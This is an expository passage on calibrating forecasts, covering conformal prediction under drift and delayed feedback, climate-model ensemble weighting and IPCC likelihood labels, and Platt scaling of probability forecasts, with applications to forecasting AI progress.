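Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the early 2000s. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, a forecaster sorts the sizes of *n* past errors, ignoring their signs, and takes the *k*-th smallest, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil.$$

Here α is the acceptable miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The interval for the next outcome extends that amount on either side of the forecast. The errors have to come from cases not used to fit the model, because models usually fit their training data more closely than new data.

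The hypothetical forecaster of AI test scores from the first section missed by 1, 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 10, 10, 13 and 13 points. For an 80% interval, *k* is 8.8 rounded up to 9, and the ninth smallest error is 13. If the next forecast is 70, the interval runs from 57 to 83. For a 95% interval, *k* would be 11, but there are only ten errors, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

This works with any model and any distribution of errors, as long as the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks, so it has a 9 in 11 chance, or 82%, of being among the nine smallest. Ties can only raise that chance.

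The 82% is an average over all the records the forecaster might have had. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of intervals built from ten errors varies from one set of errors to another, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With 100 errors, the standard deviation is 4 points.

Drift breaks exchangeability because new cases differ systematically from old ones. Suppose a forecaster has a long record of normally distributed errors, and the errors then double in size. Intervals that used to cover 80% of outcomes now cover 48%. If every new error is larger than all the earlier ones, the intervals miss every time, however long the record is.

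### Giving recent errors more weight

An obvious remedy is to count recent errors more heavily, which works like a training window with a gradual edge. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, calculated how much coverage drift can cost. Each past error gets a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the interval uses a weighted quantile in place of the ordinary one. If the cases are independent,

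$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\,d_i,$$

where *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of past case *i* and the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε per case, and each error counts ρ times as much as the next more recent one. The loss of coverage is then at most

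$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.99, keeping the loss of coverage to 5 percentage points or less requires ε to be at most 0.00025. Forgetting faster makes the bound smaller, but a 90% interval needs ρ above 0.9, because otherwise the past errors carry too little total weight and the interval becomes infinite. The bound therefore can't fall below 20ε. If the distribution moves by 0.01 per case, which for a normal distribution means its mean shifts by about a fortieth of a standard deviation, the guaranteed coverage is at most 70%.

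If conditions changed suddenly *k* cases ago, the loss in coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound falls below 5 percentage points about 300 cases after the change.

Either formula provides a guarantee only if the forecaster knows how fast the distribution is drifting or when it last changed. Barber and colleagues point out that choosing sensible weights requires only a belief that recent cases are more relevant. But if the next case is nothing like the past ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

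The loss can be much smaller than these worst cases. Barber and colleagues predicted how much electricity flowed between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time between 1996 and 1999, aiming for 90% coverage. They used full conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate outcome so it doesn't need to set data aside.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| All errors weighted equally | 85.2% | 0.565 |
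| Recent errors weighted more | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Recent data also weighted more in fitting the model | 89.3% | 0.527 |

When the researchers shuffled the data into random order, equal weighting covered 89.9%, so changes over time had caused the missing coverage. Weighting the errors restored most of that coverage but made the intervals 7% wider. Refitting the model with more weight on recent data then improved the forecasts, which made the intervals narrower than the originals.

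### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, found a way to control average coverage without knowing anything about the drift. The forecaster keeps a working miss rate α*ₜ*, which may differ from the target α, and builds each interval from past errors as if α*ₜ* were the target. After each outcome, the forecaster updates it:

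$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where err*ₜ* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits balance one miss.

| Forecast | Working miss rate | Interval issued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5% | Miss |
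| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Miss |
| 5 | −0.030 | Infinitely wide | Hit |

Once the working rate is negative, the interval includes every possible value and can't miss. The rate then rises by only 0.005 per forecast, so the intervals for forecasts 5 to 10 are all infinitely wide. After a long run of hits, the rate can rise above 1. The interval is then empty and certain to miss, which brings the rate back down.

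The working rate therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. This is enough to prove the guarantee, because the rate is also a running tally of hits and misses. Adding up the updates gives

$$\alpha_{T+1}-\alpha_1=\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

The left side can't be larger than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in either direction, so dividing by γ*T* gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

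The proof does not involve stationarity or probability. With a step of 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.1, the bound on the gap between the average miss rate and the 10% target after *T* outcomes is 0.95/(0.05*T*), or 19/*T*. After 380 outcomes, the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within 5 points of 10%. A forecaster who receives one outcome a month would need almost 32 years to collect that many. For the first 21 outcomes the bound is useless, because it exceeds 90 points, the largest gap possible.

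With a larger step, the guarantee needs fewer outcomes, but the intervals are worse. A step of 0.2 needs only 110 outcomes, but a single miss at the starting rate makes the next four intervals infinite. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments because it kept the working rate fairly stable while still letting it adapt. With that step, the same guarantee takes 3,620 outcomes.

They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% coverage. In two-year windows, the coverage of the adaptive intervals varied about as much as it would if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss. Intervals with a fixed miss rate did much worse on some stocks and failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

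*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes correct average coverage as a weaker guarantee than the one available for exchangeable data. A forecaster who knew nothing could achieve exactly 90% coverage by repeatedly issuing nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one. More plausibly, 900 forecasts with 95% coverage and 100 with 45% also average 90%, and those 100 might all fall in the period when people most needed the forecasts. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, therefore also measure coverage in the worst stretch of 100 or 250 consecutive forecasts.

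### Three AI weather models

Weather forecasting suits the adaptive method because outcomes arrive every day. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) applied it to three ensembles: Google DeepMind's GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS, and Google Research's NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with machine learning. They corrected worldwide forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation from 2022 to 2024, mostly five days ahead. They widened or narrowed the range between each ensemble's own 5% and 95% quantiles by moving both ends by the same amount, with a separate correction for each location.

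The raw ensembles generally covered too few outcomes, though NeuralGCM covered too many for precipitation at targets below 90%. GenCast's temperature forecasts were among those that needed the most correction over the Andes and India. After correction, worldwide average coverage was almost exactly 90%. It came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point in about a month. These speeds must describe averages over many locations, since a month of AIFS-ENS forecasts, issued twice a week, gives only eight or nine outcomes at each location.

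Coverage was closer to the target than the guarantee ensures. With the step of 0.01 that Asch and colleagues used, the guarantee puts coverage at one location within about 9 percentage points of the target for three years of daily GenCast forecasts, and within about 29 for the less frequent AIFS-ENS forecasts. The researchers also never issued empty intervals, although the proof requires allowing them. Coverage therefore stayed too high in some places, such as Antarctica, where NeuralGCM's quantiles and the true precipitation were often all zero.

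Wider intervals can always raise coverage. To check that the correction had not widened them wastefully, Asch and colleagues computed the CRPS, which hardly changed. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to its typical error generally moved closer to 1, its ideal value. By these measures, most of the extra width was added to forecasts that had been too narrow.

The corrected intervals also matched their stated probabilities more closely than EMOS did. The comparison may have put EMOS at a disadvantage, since EMOS was trained on the latest 30 days while the conformal method used a year of past errors. Asch and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned EMOS might do better.

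The correction was much less successful on extremes, which the researchers defined as days when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. Coverage of extreme temperatures improved but remained too low, and coverage of extreme precipitation improved only slightly. The guarantee applies to coverage across all days, not within a subset such as the extremes. For example, if extremes make up 5% of days and the intervals cover half of them, 92.1% coverage on the other days brings the total to 90%.

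However, low coverage on such days doesn't prove a forecast is miscalibrated. A forecaster who always issued the historical distribution would be calibrated in a stable climate, but their 90% interval would end at the 95th percentile and miss every extreme day by definition. A fairer test would select days for which the forecast gave a high chance of an extreme before the outcome was known.

The method corrects each location, variable and lead time separately, so it produces intervals, not a new set of simulated weather maps. You can't work out the chance of heavy rain in two cities on the same day from these intervals.

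### When outcomes arrive late

In the original method, each outcome arrives before the next forecast. A forecaster who looks five years ahead has to issue several more forecasts before the outcome is known, and the effect on the coverage guarantee depends on how the forecaster counts misses.

El Halabi and Brandt update the working rate from its value one delay earlier. For yearly forecasts made five years ahead, this creates five separate tallies, with one covering 2030, 2035 and so on, the next covering 2031, 2036 and so on. Each tally has to settle separately, so a delay of τ steps multiplies the bound by τ. With the numbers used above, the bound becomes 19τ/*T*, and a five-year delay raises the required number of forecasts from 380 to 1,900. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) also uses interleaved copies of its algorithm to handle delays.

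Asch and colleagues instead keep one tally and update it whenever an outcome comes in. While the forecaster waits, at most τ updates can push the tally further in the wrong direction, so the delay adds to the bound without multiplying it. With the same numbers, the bound is (18 + τ)/*T*, and a five-year delay requires 460 forecasts. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) derives a bound of the same form.

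Better bookkeeping can't make old information current. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the errors' memory, the time in which the correlation between errors falls to about 37%. If the correlation decays at a constant rate, the amount left after the delay is

$$e^{-\text{delay}/\text{memory}}.$$

In simulations with this kind of error, the adaptive intervals did well when the delay was shorter than the memory. When the two were about equal, the advantage mostly disappeared, and the best step size was close to the smallest one tested. If errors in forecasts of AI progress had a memory of two years and outcomes took five years to arrive, the remaining correlation would be 8%, and adapting to the errors would mostly add noise. The ratio of delay to memory was a less reliable guide when the errors' variance kept changing or when conditions switched abruptly between two states.

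Some outcomes never arrive. Wang and Simeone consider forecasters who can follow only a limited number of pending forecasts, such as a hospital that can't keep track of every patient. Their method chooses at random which forecasts to follow and for how long, then gives the outcomes it receives extra weight, so an outcome that had a one in four chance of being observed counts four times. This restores the long-run guarantee, but only because the forecaster controls the random choice. Forecasts of AI test scores may lose outcomes for reasons the forecaster doesn't control. Researchers tend to abandon a test once AI systems do very well on it, so high scores would be more likely to be missing.

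### A milestone that happens once

To limit the miss rate of a single forecast, El Halabi and Brandt have to assume stationarity again, this time of the process that changes the conditions. Their limit still depends on how much conditions change during the delay.

A forecast of when AI will take over all the coding at an AI company has only one outcome. The method would first update the working miss rate after the event, so until then the forecaster would still have the initial interval. A forecaster could add the milestone to a long sequence of monthly predictions of test scores, and the guarantee would then hold for the sequence as a whole. But every outcome counts equally, so nine correct intervals for test scores would make up for missing the milestone.

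## Climate projections: adjusting an ensemble whose target cannot yet be checked

Climate scientists have to adjust their simulations without the steady supply of outcomes that online conformal prediction needs. One of their main targets, the average global temperature late this century, has a single outcome that nobody will know for decades. Their methods for turning model runs into forecasts are a close precedent for adjusting AI timelines.

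### No outcomes to learn from

Climate averages over decades depend mostly on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds, and very little on today's weather. Scientists can't predict emissions, so they run their models under several assumed emissions pathways. Each result is a projection, a forecast that applies only if the world follows that pathway.

Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, argue that nobody will ever strictly verify a probabilistic climate projection. The world is very unlikely to follow any assumed pathway in detail, so the observed temperature will result from slightly different conditions than the projection assumed. Even if the world did follow one, waiting decades would produce only one projection and one observation to compare.

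Scientists therefore judge the models on past and present climate. This test is weaker than it seems, because most models reproduce today's average climate reasonably well and produce realistic warming over the twentieth century, yet their projections for the twenty-first diverge substantially even with identical emissions. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, describe this as a problem of extrapolation, because the models simulate a climate that nobody has experienced.

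### Models that share their mistakes

Much of the evidence comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups run the same experiments on their own models. Its third, fifth and sixth rounds are called CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Davidson's 10,000 AI trajectories all come from one model with different parameter values. CMIP's models also differ in structure, so comparing them can reveal some structural error.

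The spread among climate models can't show all the uncertainty in their projections, because the models are not a random sample of the ways the climate might work. Tebaldi and Knutti call them an "ensemble of opportunity", made up of models from whichever groups had the interest, money and computers to take part. Some groups submitted the same model at two resolutions, or one ocean model paired with two different atmosphere models. Others borrowed whole components from successful models. Many ocean models approximate small-scale mixing in the same way, and most climate models have the same biases in radiation at the Earth's surface.

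Averaging more climate models cancels only the errors they don't share, so adding models soon brings little improvement. The same is true of adding metrics to the *AI 2027* grades.

The spread of the ensemble is unreliable too. Each group tries to build the best model it can, and once its model fits observations well, the group rarely looks for other settings that fit equally well but give different projections. In 2007, the models' equilibrium climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide) ranged from about 2.0 to 4.5 °C. Studies using simpler models and evidence from past climates gave a substantial probability to values above 4.5 °C, perhaps up to 6 °C or more. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the ensemble probably covered only the minimum range of uncertainty.

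### Calling a 90% range "likely"

The simplest correction keeps the ensemble's range but assigns it a lower probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC (2013), did this in its Fifth Assessment Report. Under RCP8.5, the highest of its four pathways, the CMIP5 models projected an average warming of 3.7 °C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. Assuming a normal distribution, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 2.6 to 4.8 °C. If the spread of the models is treated as a probability distribution, warming has a 90% chance of falling in that range. The IPCC rated this outcome only "likely", which the chapter *Long-term Climate Change* defines as a probability of 66% to 100%.

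The IPCC's experts recognized that CMIP5 was not designed to explore the full uncertainty, so its spread cannot be used directly as a measure of uncertainty about the real climate. They looked for outside evidence on the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. Late-century warming is roughly proportional to this quantity under most pathways. The experts had already used several lines of evidence to assess a "likely" range for it, and that range was close to the models' 5–95% range. They therefore labelled the temperature projections "likely" too. They chose "likely" instead of "very likely" to allow for uncertainty in radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors.

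"Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. On a normal curve, the middle 66% extends 0.95 standard deviations either side of the mean, and the middle 90% extends 1.64. If the models' 90% range, 2.6 to 4.8 °C, has exactly a 66% chance of containing the outcome, the standard deviation must be 1.7 times the models' own, and the corrected 90% range would run from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. The IPCC published no such range, and because the probability could be higher than 66%, the implied widening could be anything from none to 1.7-fold. In the notation of influenza recalibration, the experts judged that *G*(0.95) − *G*(0.05) was at least 0.66, whereas Rumack and colleagues could estimate *G* from past forecasts.

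They treated the chances of passing particular temperatures in a similar way. These figures are for 2081–2100 compared with 1850–1900:

| Pathway | Warming above | Share of models | IPCC's wording | Probability it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 2 °C | 22% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| RCP4.5 | 2 °C | 79% | More likely than not | Over 50% |
| RCP6.0 | 2 °C | 100% | Likely | 66–100% |
| RCP8.5 | 4 °C | 62% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |

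Under RCP6.0, every model passed 2 °C, but the experts still called that outcome only "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66%. This caution protects against errors the models share, but a label that covers a range of probabilities is hard to score. The Brier score needs a single number, and a forecaster who always says "likely" is consistent with events that happen anywhere from 66% to 100% of the time.

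The relabelling applied only to global average temperature, from about 2050 to 2100, and only if greenhouse gas concentrations followed the pathway. The previous report, published in 2007, started from emissions instead, so its ranges included uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans would absorb. Those ranges ran from 40% below the models' average to 60% above it. Applying the same rule to 3.7 °C would give 2.2 to 5.9 °C. The 2013 range is narrower mostly because it took concentrations as given, rather than because knowledge had improved.

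For 2016–2035 the experts also favoured somewhat less warming than the models' 5–95% range, partly because some models seemed to respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. They left the late-century ranges unchanged because they couldn't work out how much the same factors would matter by then. Climate Lab Book's *Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5* welcomed the near-term projections because observations could test them within a few years.

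### Weighting models by fit and independence

Relabelling still counts every model equally. Weighting gives more influence to models that match observations, but the choice of criteria can matter more than the data. One early scheme gave models more weight for having a small bias in today's climate and for agreeing with the other models about the future. In a comparison by Tebaldi and Knutti, it changed the chance that summers in western North America would warm by more than 4 °C from 38% to 100%, and the chance of more than 5 °C from 19% to 1%, which put almost all the probability between 4 and 5 °C. Critics objected that models may agree because they share components, in which case the scheme gives them more weight for duplicating each other.

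Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, penalise copying instead. Before rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, they give model *i* the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\left(-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2\right)}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\left(-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2\right)}.$$

*Dᵢ* measures how far model *i* is from observations, so the numerator shrinks as the fit gets worse. *Sᵢⱼ* measures how far models *i* and *j* are from each other. The denominator is close to 1 for a model that resembles no other and 2 for a model with an exact copy, so the two copies together count as one model. The constant σ*_D* sets how sharply the weight falls as the fit gets worse, and σ*_S* sets how close two models must be to count as similar.

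Suppose model A projects 4.0 °C of warming, model B 4.2 °C and model C 2.5 °C. A and B are near-duplicates, with a distance of 0.1 between them, while C is at a distance of 0.9 from each. The distance from the observations is 0.6 for both A and B, and 0.5 for C. With the values Knutti and colleagues used, σ*_D* = 0.37 and σ*_S* = 0.5, the weights are as follows:

| Weighting | A | B | C | Average warming |
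|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.6 °C |
| Independence only | 26% | 26% | 48% | 3.3 °C |
| Fit only | 24% | 24% | 53% | 3.3 °C |
| Both | 16% | 16% | 67% | 3.0 °C |

C fits the observations only slightly better, but the formula gives it 2.2 times the weight for fit. With σ*_D* = 1, the ratio would be 1.1, so the result depends heavily on a constant that no observation determines.

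Knutti and colleagues applied the formula to September Arctic sea ice, where equal weighting is hard to defend. Some models simulated almost no ice in the present, and others simulated more ice in 2100 than satellites measure today. The researchers compared the models with observed ice extent, its trend, monthly temperatures and year-to-year temperature variation. Under a medium emissions pathway, the full ensemble gave an inconclusive range for 2100, while the weighted ensemble gave nearly ice-free Septembers, with a 5–95% range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

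This weighting works because the observations have a plausible physical link to the outcome. Ice reflects sunlight, so losing some of it warms the sea and melts more. A model in which this feedback is strong loses ice quickly in both the past and the future. For many other projections, nobody knows which observations matter. If the chosen observations are irrelevant, the weights are effectively random, which does little harm in a large ensemble but can badly distort a small one. The formula may also penalise two independent models for resembling each other when both are close to the truth, though Knutti and colleagues found that their results depended little on how strongly they weighted independence.

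### Using one model as the truth

To choose σ*_D*, Knutti and colleagues used a perfect-model test, which creates verification pairs inside the ensemble. They treated one model as the real world and used its simulated past as the observations for weighting the other models. They then compared the weighted models' prediction with the future that the chosen model had simulated, and repeated this with each model in turn.

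About 90% of the pretend outcomes should fall inside the 5–95% ranges. With σ*_D* below 0.37, too few did, which meant that the weighting relied too much on a few models. The weighted averages correlated best with the outcomes at even smaller values of σ*_D*, but correlation doesn't measure whether the ranges are wide enough. Choosing σ*_D* by correlation would therefore have produced an overconfident forecast.

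The duplicates made the test too easy, since a model treated as the truth is easy to predict if its duplicate remains in the ensemble. With only one model per institution, the smallest acceptable σ*_D* rose to 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider. In the three-model example, C's weight would fall from 67% to 57% and the average warming would rise to 3.2 °C.

The perfect-model test can expose a bad correction, but passing it is weak evidence that the correction works on the real climate. Suppose the models scatter around a common average with standard deviation *s*, and reality comes from a distribution with the same spread but an average one *s* higher, because every model leaves out the same process. Coverage would still be 90% in the test, but about 74% in reality, or 36% if the shared error were 2*s*.

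A stricter test would use data up to 1990 to weight the models and then check their forecasts for 2020. Knutti and colleagues explain that this is rarely possible because the early records are short and often poor, 30 years may be too little for the trend to stand out from natural variation, and modellers have already used the later data to develop their models. The test would also have only one outcome to check against. Forecasters who reweight simulated AI trajectories could run a perfect-model test with little compute, but every trajectory from one model shares that model's form, so the test would also miss errors in that form.

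### Emergent constraints

Sometimes the disagreement among the models is itself informative. If models with a high value of some observable quantity *X* also tend to have a high value of a future quantity *Y*, researchers can fit a line across the models,

$$Y=a+bX+\varepsilon,$$

then insert the real, observed *X* and read off *Y*. Climate scientists call this an emergent constraint. The variance of the resulting estimate is approximately

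$$b^2\sigma_X^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2,$$

where σ*_X* is the uncertainty in the observation and σ*_ε* is the scatter of the models around the line. Suppose the models' climate sensitivities have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, the fitted line has a slope of 2 and a scatter of 0.5 °C, and the observed *X* is uncertain by 0.15. The constrained estimate has a standard deviation of 0.58 °C, so the range shrinks by more than 40%.

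Unlike weighting, this method can give an answer outside the models' range. But the line describes how the models differ from one another, and the method works only if the same relation holds for the real climate. The relation may also be a coincidence. With 20 independent models, an unrelated variable has a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.44 in either direction. A researcher who tries 100 unrelated variables should expect about five apparent constraints, and more if some of the models are near-copies.

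Researchers can check whether a relationship found in one generation of models holds in the next. In CMIP3, models with more cloud over the Southern Ocean in the present climate tended to have higher climate sensitivity, which suggested that observations of those clouds could narrow the range of sensitivity estimates. *Reexamining the Relationship between Climate Sensitivity and the Southern Hemisphere Radiation Budget in CMIP Models* (Grise, Polvani and Fasullo, 2015) found that the relationship disappeared in CMIP5, and found no physical explanation for it in CMIP3.

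That failure was not unusual. Caldwell and colleagues tried five constraints from older model generations on CMIP5 in 2018, and only one passed, according to the reply to reviewers that Schlund and colleagues wrote for their 2020 paper. That paper, *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, tested 11 published constraints on CMIP6. Nearly all weakened, and the constrained ranges for climate sensitivity widened by about half on average. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating such a relation as evidence about the process it measures, such as a cloud feedback, because other processes also affect total sensitivity and can change between generations.

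### Models that warmed too fast

CMIP6 also made equal weighting harder to justify. Several of its models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, the top of the "very likely" range that the IPCC derived from other evidence for its Sixth Assessment Report (2021). Giving these models equal weight would have raised the projected warming for every pathway.

The IPCC used published studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections according to how well each model reproduced past warming, because models that warmed too quickly in recent decades tend to warm too quickly later. It combined these with results from an emulator, a simpler climate model that runs quickly, whose sensitivity the IPCC set to match its assessed range. For the highest-emissions scenario, this gave a best estimate of 4.4 °C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2081–2100, with a range of 3.3 to 5.7 °C.

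The IPCC called that range "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%, whereas in 2013 it had rated the raw 5–95% range only "likely". It could justify the stronger label because it no longer relied only on the ensemble's spread. The greater confidence came from better evidence about the climate's sensitivity, not from a record of successful ranges, since late-century outcomes could not yet be observed.

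### Scoring a projection with the emissions that occurred

Older climate projections can now be checked against outcomes. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. The paper counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

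A projection can fail this test even if the model is right about the climate. RealClimate (2019), where the study's authors explained their work, points out that some old models assumed a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million in 2020. Several other projections also overestimated it, by as much as 40 parts per million. To separate the two kinds of error, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in human-caused forcing and multiplied by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre:

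$$\text{implied transient response}=3.7\times\frac{\text{change in temperature}}{\text{change in forcing}}.$$

They computed this for each projection and for the real climate. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen's group at NASA published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons. After correcting for this, the model still warmed about 21% too much for a given rise in forcing (1.54 ÷ 1.27 = 1.21). Part of the remaining gap arises because the models give air temperatures everywhere while the observations use water temperatures at sea, which makes model trends look about 7% too high.

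Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and below 0 if predicting no change would have been more accurate.

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on response to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1988, high scenario | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, low scenario | 0.66 | 0.28 |
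| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's projection got the temperature right because two errors cancelled out. Like several models of the 1970s, it left out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, so its temperature responded too strongly to forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too weak. A forecaster who checked only the temperature would have trusted this projection more than the other four.

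The formula fails for the low Hansen scenario. Forcing in that scenario stayed roughly constant after 2000, but the climate takes time to respond to earlier forcing, so dividing the temperature change by the forcing change no longer measures the response properly. The method needs forcing to rise fairly steadily, at a rate not too different from the real one.

The jump from ten to 14 overstates what the correction achieved. Across the 17 projections, the skill score rose for eight, fell for eight and stayed the same for one, and the average was about 0.69 by both measures. Uncertainty about past forcing also widens the intervals, which makes the test easier to pass. The 17 projections are not independent tests either, because their periods overlap, all the outcomes come from one planet, and three of the projections came from the same 1988 model. They mostly test central estimates, so they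 provide little evidence about whether a 90% range would have held 90% of outcomes. Even so, most of these models did much better than a prediction of no change, including several from the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had recently been cooling. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report repeated both comparisons with newer temperature data in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

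Forecasters can use this method for any conditional forecast if they record the assumed inputs and keep the model in a form others can run. Once the outcome is known, they replace the assumed inputs with the real ones and score the new result. Suppose someone predicts that AI systems will gain 20 points on a test in two years if computing power doubles four times. It doubles only three times, and the score rises by 15 points. The original forecast was 5 points too high, but the predicted gain of 5 points per doubling was right.

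Scoring an AI forecast with the real inputs inserted has two dangers. A forecaster who decides after a miss what counts as an input can excuse almost any error, so the forecaster has to list the inputs in advance. AI's inputs also depend much more on its outputs than emissions have so far depended on temperature. In Davidson's model, for example, spending depends on how capable AI already is, so inserting the real spending would hide any mistake in how the model predicts spending. Hausfather and colleagues scored climate projections both with and without the real inputs, and an AI forecaster would have even more reason to do both.

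### Judgement expressed as probability

Stainforth and colleagues object to turning these ensembles into probabilities at all. They argue that nobody can meaningfully calibrate a complex climate model for conditions outside all experience, so using observations to weight models and reporting the result as the chance of a real event misleads the people who rely on it. The Fifth Assessment Report partly concedes this by describing its "likely" ranges as expert assessments that "are not probabilistic", although "likely" stands for a probability of at least 66%.

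Rougier (2007), in *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations*, uses a climate model to make probabilistic statements about the climate itself, which requires judging the model's imperfections. Leaving the raw output unadjusted is also a judgement, that the models have no error in common, and usually a worse one. Someone designing a sea wall has to choose a height even if scientists don't provide a probability.

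This is a good reason to adjust the range, but only a record of similar judgements could show whether the adjusted ranges are calibrated. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) recommended no single method for probabilistic projections and asked scientists to tell users their assumptions and how much the results depended on them. Knutti and colleagues ask anyone who weights models to also publish the unweighted results, so that readers can see how much the weighting changed the forecast.

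## Human panels and language models: recalibrating probabilities on short-term questions

Human panels and, more recently, language models answer large numbers of yes-or-no questions about the coming weeks or months, such as whether an airline will file for bankruptcy by May. Hundreds of these questions can resolve within a year, so researchers can measure whether correcting the probabilities makes them more accurate. Climate scientists, by contrast, could not check whether the IPCC's "likely" ranges were labeled correctly.

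### Platt scaling

The standard correction for yes-or-no forecasts works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p*, written logit *p*, is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is 0 at 50%, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. Platt scaling replaces *p* with a corrected probability *p′*, where

$$\operatorname{logit} p' = a + b\,\operatorname{logit} p.$$

The constant *a* raises or lowers every forecast, which corrects someone who says yes too often or too rarely. The constant *b* moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is below 1. With enough past questions, a forecaster can fit both by finding the values that would have given the best average log score. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.73, the correction has these effects:

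| Stated probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected probability | 50% | 67% | 81% | 92% | 98% | 99.8% |

Moving probabilities away from 50% is called extremizing. It helps forecasters who are too cautious and harms those who are not. If events with a stated probability *p* happen with frequency *q*, the correction changes the expected Brier score by

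$$(p'-q)^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The correction helps only if *q*, the actual frequency of such events, is closer to the corrected probability *p′* than to the stated probability *p*. For a stated 70%, *q* must be above about 76%. The correction improves the score by 0.010 per question if such events happen 80% of the time, but worsens it by 0.013 if they happen 70% of the time.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

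A panel's average can need extremizing even if every member is calibrated. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each receive an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says either 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both say 80%, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so the event happens 94% of the time, even though their average is 80%.

The same thing happens with any calibrated forecasts that differ from one another. The covariance between a calibrated forecast and the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. For the average of several forecasts, the covariance with the outcome is therefore the mean of their variances, which exceeds the variance of the average unless the forecasts are identical. If *n* forecasts have equal variances and every pair has correlation ρ, a line fitted to outcomes against the average forecast has the slope

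$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\bar p)}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

A slope of 1 would be consistent with calibration, and a steeper slope means that the average is too close to 50%. The two forecasters above have a correlation of 0.36, so the slope is 1.47. When their average is 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. The same formula gave the number of independent metrics behind the *AI 2027* grades.

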